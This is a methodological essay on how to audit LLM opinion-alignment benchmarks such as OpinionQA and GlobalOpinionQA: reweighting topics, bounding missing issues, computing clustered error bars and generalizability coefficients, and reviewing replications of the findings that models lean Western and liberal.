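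Later events can also change what an old question means. One of OpinionQA's four abortion questions asks whether there are any situations in which abortion should be allowed. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, which allowed states to ban it. People can still answer the question, but the choice now has different consequences than it did for Pew's respondents. The auditor should therefore give each issue on the list a start date, note any major changes since then, and compare these dates with the interview dates.

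Missing issues from before July 2021 are harder to confirm without reading all the questions, but the number of questions under a topic limits how many issues they can cover. Santurkar and colleagues put only four questions under the justice system. One is about whether people convicted of crimes spend too much or too little time in prison. The other three cannot cover all four of the death penalty, cash bail, solitary confinement and the trial of children as adults, unless one question covers two of these. Some of these issues may appear under another topic, so the auditor should search the whole benchmark before calling them missing.

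National pollsters also have little reason to ask about local disputes. OpinionQA's smallest poll had 2,524 respondents, so a state with 2 percent of the population would supply about 50 of them. That is too few to measure opinion on how the state should divide its water between farms and cities, and most of the other respondents would know little about the issue. State ballots and local news are better places to find such disputes.

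Disputes within a religious or ethnic group can be missing for a similar reason. Santurkar and colleagues found that all the models they tested represented Mormons poorly, but they used questions that Pew wrote for the whole country. Their result therefore does not show how well the models reflect disagreements among Mormons, for example about the role of women in their church.

Native Americans are even harder to study with OpinionQA. Its racial categories are White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Other, and Native Americans who are not Hispanic would normally fall under "Other". So even if the benchmark had a question on tribal land, it could not show how closely a model's answer matched Native American opinion. An auditor could find disputes over tribal land in tribal newspapers and court cases, but would need another survey to learn how many people are on each side.

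## Calculating how far question selection moves the result

An auditor can use the topic counts and a list of missing issues to calculate whether a benchmark's conclusion depends on its choice of questions. Most of the calculations require only the model's score with each group on each topic, which anyone can compute from data such as OpinionQA's. The calculation for missing topics also requires an assumption about questions the benchmark does not contain.

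### When new weights reverse the order

The alignment score is the sum of each topic's weight times the model's score on that topic. Here is an invented model with two groups and two topics:

| | Score with group A | Score with group B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Topic 2 | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Overall, weights 90/10 | 0.780 | 0.744 | 0.036 |
| Overall, weights 50/50 | 0.70 | 0.76 | −0.06 |

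The last two rows describe the same answers from the same model. If A leads by $d_1$ on topic 1 and B leads by $d_2$ on topic 2, the order flips when the weight of topic 2 passes

$$w_2^* = \frac{d_1}{d_1 + d_2} = \frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.18} = 0.25$$

This threshold is useful because people seldom agree on exact weights. Two people who would give topic 2 weights of 10 and 20 percent will both conclude that the model is closer to A. They only need to settle their disagreement if one wants more than 25 percent and the other wants less.

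With more topics, the overall lead is still a weighted average of the topic leads, so it falls between the smallest and the largest of them. If the same group leads on every topic, no choice of weights can reverse the overall order. An auditor should therefore look for topics where the other group leads before arguing about weights.

### OpinionQA's scores by group and topic

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all from 2022 or earlier. Their results are now history and do not describe current models, but few studies report enough detail to show how the calculations work. These are the scores of four OpenAI models, the first two trained only on internet text and the last two also on human demonstrations or feedback:

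| Model | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives | Liberal lead over conservatives | Same lead with answer options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.798 | 0.822 | 0.810 | −0.012 | −0.018 |
| davinci | 0.774 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.748 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.721 | 0.705 | 0.683 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

The leads are small. For text-davinci-002, shuffling the options more than doubled the liberal lead, so prompting alone can move the result by as much as the original lead. For davinci, shuffling reversed the order of liberals and conservatives, although moderates stayed ahead of both.

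The researchers also checked whether each model was closest to the same group on every topic. For each demographic trait, such as income or ideology, they found the group that the model matched best across the 23 broad topics, then calculated the share of topics on which that group was also the closest. Averaged over traits, this share ranged from 0.388 for text-ada-001 to 0.622 for ada. Most traits have four to six groups, so choosing the closest group at random would give a share of about a quarter. The models were more consistent than chance, but even the most consistent one was closest to a different group on more than a third of topics.

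This measure can make a model look less consistent than it is. A move from "liberal" on one topic to "very liberal" on the next counts as a change of group, just like a move to "very conservative". A lead of 0.001 also counts the same as a lead of 0.1.

Because this measure weights topics equally, religion counts for 4.3 percent of it, compared with 0.8 percent of the headline score. The group closest to a model "overall" can therefore depend on which measure is used.

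Religion is also the topic on which text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to conservatives, despite being closer to liberals overall. New topic weights could therefore reverse the overall result in principle, but only if religion got a lot of weight. Suppose that conservatives led by 0.05 on religion for text-davinci-002, an invented figure, and that none of the 12 religion questions also belonged to another topic. The liberal lead on everything else would then be 0.0196, and the order would flip only if religion's weight rose above 28 percent. Equal topic weights would give religion far less than that. The conservative lead on religion therefore gives little reason to doubt the headline result, though it is a good reason not to extend that result to religion.

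### Bounding the effect of missing topics

A missing topic has no score to reweight, but the auditor can still calculate how large the opposite lead on it would have to be. Let $g$ be the lead of group A on the topics the benchmark covers, $h$ its lead on the missing ones, and $m$ the missing share of the target set. The lead over the whole target set is

$$D = (1-m)\,g + m\,h$$

$D$ is negative, meaning that group B leads, when

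$$h < -\frac{1-m}{m}\,g$$

If 20 percent of the target set is missing, $(1-m)/m$ is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The liberal lead for text-davinci-002 is 0.767 − 0.748 = 0.019, so conservatives would have to lead by more than 4 × 0.019 = 0.076 on the missing topics to reverse the overall result. For text-davinci-003 the liberal lead is 0.721 − 0.683 = 0.038, and conservatives would have to lead by more than 4 × 0.038 = 0.152.

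Whether leads that large are possible depends on how far apart the groups are. OpinionQA's distance is a metric, which means, among other things, that going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. For a model $M$ and groups $A$ and $B$, this gives

$$|d(M,A) - d(M,B)| \le d(A,B)$$

Here $d$ is the Wasserstein distance divided by its largest possible value, and a score on one question is $1 - d$. Because $d$ is a metric, a model's scores with two groups cannot differ by more than the distance between the groups. If liberals and conservatives were only 0.05 apart on the missing topics, the order of their scores could not reverse for either text-davinci model with 20 percent missing. The same argument applies to GlobalOpinionQA, because the Jensen-Shannon distance it uses is also a metric.

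Suppose the groups are on average $\delta$ apart on the missing topics. The smallest missing share that could reverse the order is then $g/(g+\delta)$:

| Average distance between liberals and conservatives on missing topics | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 43% |
| 0.10 | 16% | 28% |
| 0.20 | 9% | 16% |

The gun question from Pew's 2017 survey gives some idea of which row is realistic. Democrats chose "A great deal" 28 percentage points more often than Republicans. To make the two parties' answers match, at least that share would have to move at least one of the three steps, so the parties were at least 0.28/3, or 0.093, apart. On questions that divide Americans about as much as this one, the result for text-davinci-002 could reverse if about a sixth of the target set is missing.

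A reversal is possible but still far from likely. The lead reaches its limit only if the model's answers match one group's or lie beyond them, on the side away from the other group. On a four-point scale, this could happen if the model always picks the last option and one group's answers lean further towards that option throughout. A model with answers between the two groups' would have a smaller lead or none.

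The claim that a model is *closest* to liberals is much easier to overturn than the claim that it is closer to liberals than to conservatives. For text-davinci-002, liberals led moderates by 0.004. If the missing topics made up 20 percent of the full set, a moderate lead of only 0.016 on them would erase that gap. The auditor should do the calculation for the exact comparison in the published conclusion.

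The bound also depends on the covered topics being weighted correctly. If they are not, the auditor should reweight them and use the resulting lead in the formula.

### Resampling topics and surveys

An error bar can show how much a benchmark's result depends on which questions were selected. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of questions. The standard error then describes how much the average score would vary from one such sample to another.

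To compare two groups, the auditor should subtract the model's score with group B from its score with group A on each question, then calculate the standard error of the average difference. Combining separate standard errors for the two scores as if they were independent ignores that both scores use the same questions. A question on which the model's answer is odd usually lowers its scores with both groups, and subtraction removes most of that shared variation.

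Treating each question as a separate draw makes the error bar too narrow when questions arrive in groups, like those from OpinionQA's fifteen polls. Miller adjusts for this by adding up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. Applied to the leads, the formula is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $d_i$ is the lead on question $i$, $\bar d$ is the average lead and $c$ is a cluster, such as a survey. If the questions in a survey all deviate in the same direction, their deviations reinforce each other and the error grows.

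In an extreme invented case, a benchmark has ten surveys of ten questions each, and the lead is the same on every question within a survey. Group A leads by 0.06 in seven surveys and group B leads by 0.08 in three, so A's average lead is 0.018. If the 100 questions are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.006 and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.005 to 0.031, which suggests that A is ahead. If they are treated as ten clusters, one per survey, the standard error is 0.020 and the interval runs from −0.022 to 0.058, so either group could be ahead.

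The size of the adjustment varies in real tests. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. For RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a comparison of models' research ideas, resampled whole groups of related comparisons, and the intervals for four models widened by 11 to 27 percent. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples, so wider intervals do not always change a conclusion.

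Survey statisticians have a formula for estimating the effect in advance. Clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect, $1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$, where $\bar n$ is the average cluster size and $\rho$ is the correlation between questions in the same cluster. OpinionQA has about 100 questions per survey, so even if $\rho$ were only 0.05, the design effect would be about 5.9, and the 1,498 questions would give about as much precision as 250 independent ones.

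The auditor can also resample by computer, a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw fifteen surveys at random from the fifteen, allowing the same survey to come up more than once.
2. Keep all the questions in each drawn survey and recalculate the lead.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the middle 95 percent of the leads, and the share of draws in which the order reversed.

The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters in this way. Resampling surveys suits OpinionQA because its builders selected whole surveys. It also keeps together questions that Pew asked as a list, such as those about which traits men and women show as leaders. Resampling topics is better for estimating how the result would have differed if Pew had asked about other subjects. However, OpinionQA's topics overlap, so the auditor must first assign each question one main topic.

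Fifteen is a small number of clusters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a common guideline of at least 50. It notes that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time gives one 8 to 12 percent of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that standard intervals also fail for small sets of clustered questions, and recommends a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own average, which varies around an overall average. That model is for answers that are right or wrong, so an auditor would have to adapt it to alignment scores, which can take any value from 0 to 1.

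### Leaving out one topic at a time

An interval shows how uncertain a lead is, but not which topic is responsible for it. To find out, the auditor can remove each topic in turn and recalculate. If a topic has weight $w_T$ and a lead of $d_T$, the lead without it is

$$D_{-T} = \frac{D - w_T\, d_T}{1 - w_T}$$

Removing a topic reverses the order when $w_T\, d_T$ is greater than $D$. Gender attitudes account for 10.3 percent of OpinionQA's questions, so removing them would reverse the order for text-davinci-002 only if liberals led by more than 0.184 on those questions. For the larger topic of news, social media, data and privacy, the lead would have to be more than 0.144. Removing the four abortion questions could not reverse the order, because they are only 0.27 percent of the total and a lead cannot exceed 1.

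Removing topics one at a time can miss a shared cause. If the same partisan divide produces the lead on both climate and guns, the ranking may stay the same when either topic is removed but reverse when both are. The auditor should also try removing groups of related topics, chosen before seeing the results.

### Why contested questions change the scale

Leads from the full benchmark are not comparable with leads from a set of contested questions. The inequality above implies that when liberals and conservatives answer a question alike, the model must score almost the same with both, whatever its own answer is. Such questions pull the average lead on the full benchmark towards zero.

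The 500-question set on which Santurkar and colleagues tested steering leaves out many of these questions. If the other 998 questions contributed nothing to text-davinci-002's lead, a lead of 0.019 on the full set would be 0.057 on the 500, even though the model's answers were the same. A reader who saw only the second figure might think the model was three times as partisan.

The scores themselves also shift. When prompted to answer as a liberal, text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 with liberals on the 500 questions, compared with 0.721 on the full set without steering. The difference between these scores combines the effect of the prompt with the effect of the different questions, so the researchers compared steered and unsteered scores on the same 500 questions.

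An auditor can make leads from different question sets more comparable by dividing the average lead by the average distance between the two groups. The result always lies between −1 and 1. A lead of 0.02 on questions where the groups are 0.05 apart becomes 0.4, while a lead of 0.03 where they are 0.15 apart becomes 0.2. The smaller lead is therefore the stronger lean relative to the largest lead possible on its questions. Dividing does not correct for a filter that favours some topics over others, so the auditor should still report the topic weights of both sets.

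### Country averages with gaps

Because Durmus and colleagues score each country only on the questions people there answered, a difference between two countries' scores can come from the questions alone. Suppose again that two countries have answers to all 353 World Values Survey questions, but the first also has answers to 2,000 Pew questions and the second to only 300. If a model scores 0.70 with both countries on the World Values Survey questions and 0.60 with both on the Pew questions, its overall score is 0.615 with the first country and 0.654 with the second. On a map of the results, the model would look closer to the second country, even though it matches both equally well on each source.

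The simplest fix is to use only the questions that both countries answered. If the second country's 300 Pew questions are all among the first country's 2,000, the countries share 653 questions, and the model scores 0.654 with both. This works well for two countries, but the set of shared questions shrinks as more countries are added. Comparing countries two at a time keeps more questions, but each pair then uses a different set. The results can therefore be circular, with the first country ahead of the second, the second ahead of the third and the third ahead of the first.

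Another repair keeps all the data and estimates how hard each question is to match:

$$s_{cq} = a_c + b_q + e_{cq}$$

Here $s_{cq}$ is the model's score with country $c$ on question $q$, $a_c$ is the country's adjusted score, $b_q$ is the question's effect and $e_{cq}$ is what remains. In the example, Pew's questions have an effect 0.10 lower than the others, and the two countries have the same adjusted score. The method assumes that a question is equally hard for every country. That is doubtful for questions about foreign powers, where the model may match American opinion of the United States well and Japanese opinion badly. An auditor should report the adjusted scores next to the scores on shared questions, and look into any country whose rank differs a lot between the two.

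### Generalizability theory

Each method so far deals with one way the questions could have differed. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with several at once. It treats a measurement as one sample from all the measurements someone could have made. Researchers call the conditions that could have varied, such as the topic or the question, facets, and they estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each facet and from combinations of facets.

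For one model, several groups, and questions sorted into topics, the score can be split up like this:

$$X_{gtq} = \mu + \nu_g + \nu_t + \nu_{q(t)} + \nu_{gt} + \nu_{gq(t)}$$

$\mu$ is the overall average, and $\nu_g$ is how much closer than average the model is to group $g$. The terms $\nu_t$ and $\nu_{q(t)}$ measure how easily the model matches all groups on a topic and on a question within it. These two cancel when every group answers the same questions, but not when a country is missing some. The term $\nu_{gt}$ is large when the model is unusually close to a group on one topic, as text-davinci-002 was to conservatives on religion. The last term measures the same effect for single questions, plus any noise.

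The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in the groups' average scores that would carry over to other topics and questions from the same population:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{gt}^2}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma_{gq}^2}{n_t\, n_q}}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the matching term, $n_t$ is the number of topics and $n_q$ the number of questions per topic. Suppose that $\sigma_g^2$ is 0.0004, $\sigma_{gt}^2$ is 0.0036 and $\sigma_{gq}^2$ is 0.01. The auditor can then predict how different designs would perform:

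| Topics | Questions per topic | Total questions | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.75 |

Asking ten times as many questions on the same topics barely helps, because the term for topics is divided only by the number of topics. Spreading the original 100 questions over 100 topics helps far more. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about tests judged by language models, where only adding judges, not test items, reduces the error from judges that favour particular systems. It also warns that the variance between the systems is estimated from very few data points. A benchmark that compares five ideological groups has the same problem, so its coefficient would be very imprecise.

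*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied the theory to preferences that models express about matters such as shutdown and memory loss. Hung put the same 15 outcomes to eight models through five prompt formats, five times each. Five models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. The prompt format accounted for 87.6 percent of the variance that distinguished one model from another, and the coefficient was 0.348. He estimated that raising the coefficient to 0.80 would take about 38 formats. The 87.6 percent figure stayed between 77.7 and 93.4 percent when he left out each format or model in turn, or a group of four outcomes.

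That study varied the format and kept the outcomes fixed, so we can infer little about survey topics from its figures. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) is more relevant because it treated the choice of safety benchmark as a facet. The tendency of particular models to do well on particular benchmarks accounted for about 58.8 percent of the random variance. But the analysis covered only five models and four benchmarks. Three alternative versions, one of which dropped a benchmark, gave coefficients of 0.58, 0.00 and 0.37, all with intervals that included zero.

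There is also evidence that some comparisons can hold when the topic changes. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models scenarios on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. The order of the models held across topics, roles and languages, even where scores shifted by more than 20 percent of the scale. But they compared models with each other, whereas OpinionQA mainly measures which group a single model is closest to, and their scenarios have no human answers to compare with. Their results alone therefore can't show that a statement such as "this model is more secular than that one" survives a change of questions better than "this model is closest to liberals", though that is reasonable to expect.

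### Errors these calculations cannot detect

Resampling can draw only from existing surveys. If all fifteen surveys omit an issue because pollsters consider it too local or too sensitive, every resample omits it too, as does every version with one topic removed. The variance estimates of generalizability theory have the same limit, because they describe only topics like the ones already in the data.

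More data can even make the problem harder to notice. Liberals lead by 0.038 for text-davinci-003 on the questions the surveys cover. If a fifth of the target set were missing and conservatives led by 0.16 on that part, they would lead by about 0.002 over the whole set. Adding fifteen more surveys that avoid the same issues would narrow the interval around 0.038 by about 30 percent, and the auditor would wrongly become more confident that liberals lead overall.

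The bound allows for missing topics, but the auditor has to supply the missing share and the distance between the groups. An outside list of contested issues can support an estimate of the missing share, but the distance is a guess unless some other survey has asked about those issues.

A framing shared by all the questions is just as hard to detect. If every question on religious law presents it as an alternative to democracy, none of them can be used to identify people who want both, and the answers will still be consistent across surveys. Replications on other archives can reveal this error only if those archives frame the questions differently. These calculations also can't determine the right topic weights, so someone still has to choose and defend them.

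## Testing whether a finding holds when the questions change

Repeating a study with questions from another archive can reveal errors that resampling the benchmark's own questions would miss. Researchers have reported two findings often enough to make this check possible: that models reflect the opinions of Western publics, and that models tuned on human feedback lean liberal.

A replication independently confirms a finding only if different pollsters wrote its questions, preferably on different subjects. Getting the same result from newer models with the same questions shows only that the finding was not specific to the older models.

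*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that used standardised surveys to evaluate models' values. Nine took questions from the World Values Survey, and a tenth, by Durmus and colleagues, took some of its questions from there.

### Two early results on Western publics

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues asked one Anthropic model the GlobalOpinionQA questions. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They thought this was probably because of its training, since most of the text was in English and most of the human feedback came from North Americans.

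They also asked the model how someone from a named country would answer. Overall, this moved its answers towards that country's, but on some questions they overshot. On sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "Morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent by default and 73.9 percent when asked how a Russian would answer, though only about 31 percent of Russians had chosen it. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages.

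Tao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024). They put the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map to five GPT models and compared the results with those from 107 countries. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, the models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

The two results are partly independent. GlobalOpinionQA's 353 World Values Survey questions probably include most of the ten map questions. But 86 percent of the benchmark comes from Pew, so the few shared questions could not have produced its result.

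### The same ten questions again

Nguyen and Ahmad put the same ten questions to twelve models in 2026. Two refused too many questions to have a position on the map. These are the positions of the other ten under a neutral prompt:

| Model | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) | Traditional (−) to secular-rational (+) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
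| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Average of the ten | 2.97 | 0.59 |
| Reference point from Tao and colleagues | 3.35 | 0.50 |

The average is only 0.39 map units from the reference point, and all ten models are on the self-expression side, including the four from Chinese developers. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western bias replicates.

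The vertical axis, which runs from traditional to secular values, gives weaker support. Four models are on the traditional side and two are far up the secular side, so the average is close to the reference point mainly because the two groups offset each other. The ten questions give stronger support to the claim that models favour self-expression than to the claim that they resemble Protestant Europe, which is also known for secular values.

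Nguyen and Ahmad interpret the clustering as reflecting how researchers have given models this survey (ten questions, in English, reduced to two dimensions) more than what the models were trained on. They had included AceGPT-7B, which had extra training on Arabic text and might have landed nearer to Arab countries, but they could not place it because it refused to answer the question about national pride.

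Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure with five models whose weights are public, including Llama 4 and GPT-OSS. They report that the earlier findings extend to these models, and that telling a model it is a citizen of a country still moves its answers towards that country's. An automated search for better prompts moved the answers closer in most settings.

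Both teams show that the result extends beyond OpenAI's proprietary models. They asked the same ten questions, so neither independently confirms it on other issues.

### More questions from the World Values Survey

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared eight models with respondents in 66 countries and regions on 144 opinion questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They showed each model five examples, asked it to write out the percentage of answers for each option, and scored the result with OpinionQA's formula. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862.

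Alignment was again higher with Western countries, with some exceptions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, compared with 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. It also scored surprisingly high with Mongolia and Slovakia, and its alignment with China was not high.

A country can score well simply because its people's answers are close to the world average. To check this, Liu and colleagues also scored the average human distribution against each country. The useful figure for country $c$ is then

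$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{model}}(c) - \mathcal{A}_{\text{average}}(c)$$

which is positive when the model matches the country better than the world average does. For DeepSeek-R1 it was close to zero for the United States, positive for some developed countries, and negative for most others. It was also negative for Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, so their high scores do not show a lean towards them. An auditor should calculate this baseline for every new question set, because the countries nearest the average depend on the questions.

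The team also compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with older waves, using 75 questions that appear in waves 5, 6 and 7. Both models were closest to the answers from wave 7. The comparison covers only countries whose answers the models matched about as well as the world average did, so the result may not hold for countries they match badly.

All 144 questions come from the World Values Survey wave that GlobalOpinionQA also uses, so the two sets probably overlap a lot. The study extends the Western finding to newer models and to many more questions than the map is based on, but not to questions from other surveys.

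Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used the same wave to test whether models favour the country where they were built. They asked an American, a Polish and a Chinese model to answer as 63 types of people from three countries, defined by sex, age and education. None did best on its own country, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst on China. The Polish model's five worst cases were all elderly Americans. After the researchers trained it on those cases, its five worst were all elderly Chinese. These tests measure how well models imitate people, not whose views they give by default, but the results count against the idea that models simply imitate Westerners best.

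In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) combined the World Values Survey with another archive, the Arab Opinion Index. They put 864 questions to 26 models and compared the answers with averages from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. On the 29 questions they considered most sensitive, such as those on gender equality and religious tolerance, the models scored 0.73 with Palestine and 0.53 with Algeria. The study shows that a single label such as "non-Western" hides large differences, but it cannot confirm that models are closer to the West because it has no Western country for comparison.

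These studies disagree about whether asking questions in a country's own language improves alignment. Liu and colleagues found that it did in over 82 percent of 240 cases, with the average score for China rising from 0.812 to 0.837. Zahraei and colleagues found that switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the score by 0.050 on average, and Durmus and colleagues had seen no clear benefit. The teams used different languages, models and scoring methods. Liu and colleagues also used official translations of their questions, while Durmus and colleagues had the model translate the questions. These results don't show whether the choice of questions contributed to the disagreement.

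### Questions from other surveys

Wightman and colleagues provide the best evidence from outside the World Values Survey, using the European Social Survey. The ten models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, matched people in Scandinavia and central Europe best and people in some Balkan and Baltic countries worst. Sweden's score was 0.090 higher than Bulgaria's.

Richer and better-educated people also had higher scores, so the gap between countries might have come from differences in income and education. The researchers tested this by reweighting each country's respondents to give all countries a similar mix of social groups. The differences between countries hardly changed.

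This is mostly independent confirmation, since a different organisation wrote the questions. The subjects still overlap somewhat, because both surveys ask whether most people can be trusted and how important obedience is for children, which are among the subjects of the ten map questions. The study also covers only Europe and Israel, so it shows a gradient within Europe but can't show whether models are closer to Swedes than to Egyptians.

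Even within this survey, the result depended on the questions. Country of residence alone explained 7 to 28 percent of the variation in individuals' alignment on the questions that every model answered, but it explained much less for most models on the 21 questions about personal values.

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), Sukiennik and colleagues used Geert Hofstede's questionnaire on national cultures to compare ten models with 20 countries. The United States was the best match, which supports the Western finding with a different set of questions. But the models' answers for all the countries were close together, near the middle of nearly every scale. A country with middling answers would look well matched even if a model knew nothing about it, so the researchers adjusted their measure for this.

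Some researchers have started using the regional surveys that earlier benchmarks ignored:

- *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses three Pew surveys on religion and social attitudes that cover 12 Asian countries and territories. One of them is the Indian survey with questions on caste. These questions differ from those in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, but the same organisation chose them.
- *SimBench* (2025) includes 213 questions from Afrobarometer, with about 52,900 responses per question on average. It tests how well a model can simulate people's answers.

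Neither source alone is enough to determine whether models' answers are closer to Western opinion. The Asian surveys include no Western respondents for comparison, and a model that predicts Ghanaian opinion well when asked to may still give answers typical of Americans by default.

The Western finding therefore holds when the questions come from Pew's global surveys, the World Values Survey or, as a gradient within Europe, the European Social Survey. These sources all tend to use questions that make sense in many countries. The finding has not been tested on disputes that matter mainly outside the West, such as chiefs' power over land.

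### Do tuned models still lean liberal?

OpenAI tuned text-davinci-003 on human feedback, and its answers to OpinionQA's questions, which come from Pew surveys, were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. Models without this tuning were not clearly closer to liberals.

Rozado found the same contrast with different questions. As Czolgowski and Iyasele summarise his work, most conversational models gave left-leaning answers on political orientation tests, while versions not tuned for conversation were comparatively neutral. Because the questions did not come from Pew, his results independently support both the lean and its link to tuning. However, these tests measure something different, since they place a model on a scale that the test designers chose and don't compare its answers with those of actual liberals and conservatives.

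Czolgowski and Iyasele also describe a study in which Qu and Wang asked ChatGPT to simulate World Values Survey respondents in six countries. Its answers overrepresented liberal and privileged views. This study uses yet another archive, but ChatGPT was imitating other people, so the result may reflect poor imitation of conservatives rather than the model's own lean.

A test based on United States Supreme Court cases gave a less clear result. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) took its political issues from these cases and compared models with Democrats and Republicans, using survey questions that had two possible answers. The models' answers aligned significantly with their training text but did not align as strongly with surveyed opinion. This does not refute OpinionQA, because models can match both parties weakly and still match one slightly better. But if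 a liberal lean dominated models' answers on every kind of American issue, one might expect clearer confirmation here. The cases are also a selected set, since the Court decides which disputes to hear.

Other work on American opinion mostly tests how well models imitate people. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers ask a model to play many invented people and combine their answers into a synthetic poll. It also notes that only a handful of studies compare performance across topics, and that these cover only a few types of question. There is therefore little evidence on whether a liberal lean on one topic carries over to another.

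In a European study of newer models, Wightman and colleagues found that religious people had lower alignment scores than non-religious people, and that Muslims had the lowest scores of any social group, 0.051 below Protestants. They suggest that traditional views may explain this, because most models either support equal rights on questions about women and gay people or refuse to answer. This is compatible with OpinionQA's finding that tuned models were closer to conservatives on religion, because that finding covers only questions about religion, whereas Wightman and colleagues used religious people's answers to all the questions.

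The European evidence covers only part of what "liberal" means. The selected questions cover gender equality and tolerance of gay people, for example, but not immigration. The researchers also did not report scores by left-right position. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini always gave the most accepting answer to the map question on whether homosexuality is justifiable. It is therefore fair to say that several models give liberal answers on sexuality across more than one survey. The case for a general liberal lean in current models is weaker because it still depends heavily on Pew's questions, political tests and older models.

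### Changes that have nothing to do with the questions

Two studies can reach different results on identical questions if they format them differently. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options and asked for either a number or the full text of an answer. These format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

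The answer options also matter. In an earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues, models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. When Khan and colleagues let a model say it was indifferent, the main findings did not replicate.

Libovický found that how a model produces its answers can matter even more. He put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models and measured the squared difference between their average answers and a country's, on scales from 0 to 1. The same measure between pairs of countries' human populations ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran.

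The difference between Mistral 7B and the American public was 0.022 when the model reasoned first and its answers were sampled repeatedly. It was 0.188 when the model instead produced the single most likely continuation at each step. The questions were the same, but the first difference is similar to that between two Western countries, while the second is larger than that between any two countries compared.

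Another problem with the better-scoring setup was that the model's answers were close to the American average but were not correlated with each other in the way Americans' answers are. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may also think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these correlations in the model's answers with those in the survey. The distance between Mistral and Americans was 1.62, while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

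Tone can also change a model's answers. Nguyen and Ahmad made the instructions friendly or combative, which shifted Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. In 25 of 29 variations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question about homosexuality differently than it did with a reference prompt. The effect of wording also depends on the question. The question about God became the least reliable of the ten when the researchers asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, a change they made partly to avoid a refusal.

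In contrast, Liu and colleagues found their country results very stable. When they shuffled the answer options, the new country scores correlated with the old ones at 0.966 or higher for every model. The stability may be because they asked models to write out percentages and gave them examples. A correlation is also unaffected by any change that is equal across countries. If a new prompt lowered every country's score by 0.05, the correlation would still be 1. The order of countries can therefore be more reliable than a model's score for any one country.

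These effects make it hard to interpret disagreements between studies that use different questions. Suppose one team finds a liberal lead of 0.04 with Pew's questions, and another finds none with questions from court cases. If the second team also used a newer model and a different prompt, those changes may explain the entire difference in results.

### The missing direct test

A direct test would score one model against one population on the archive's questions and on a set drawn independently from a list of contested issues. It would use the same prompts, answer format and scoring formula for both sets. None of the studies above runs this test for either finding.

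Several come close:

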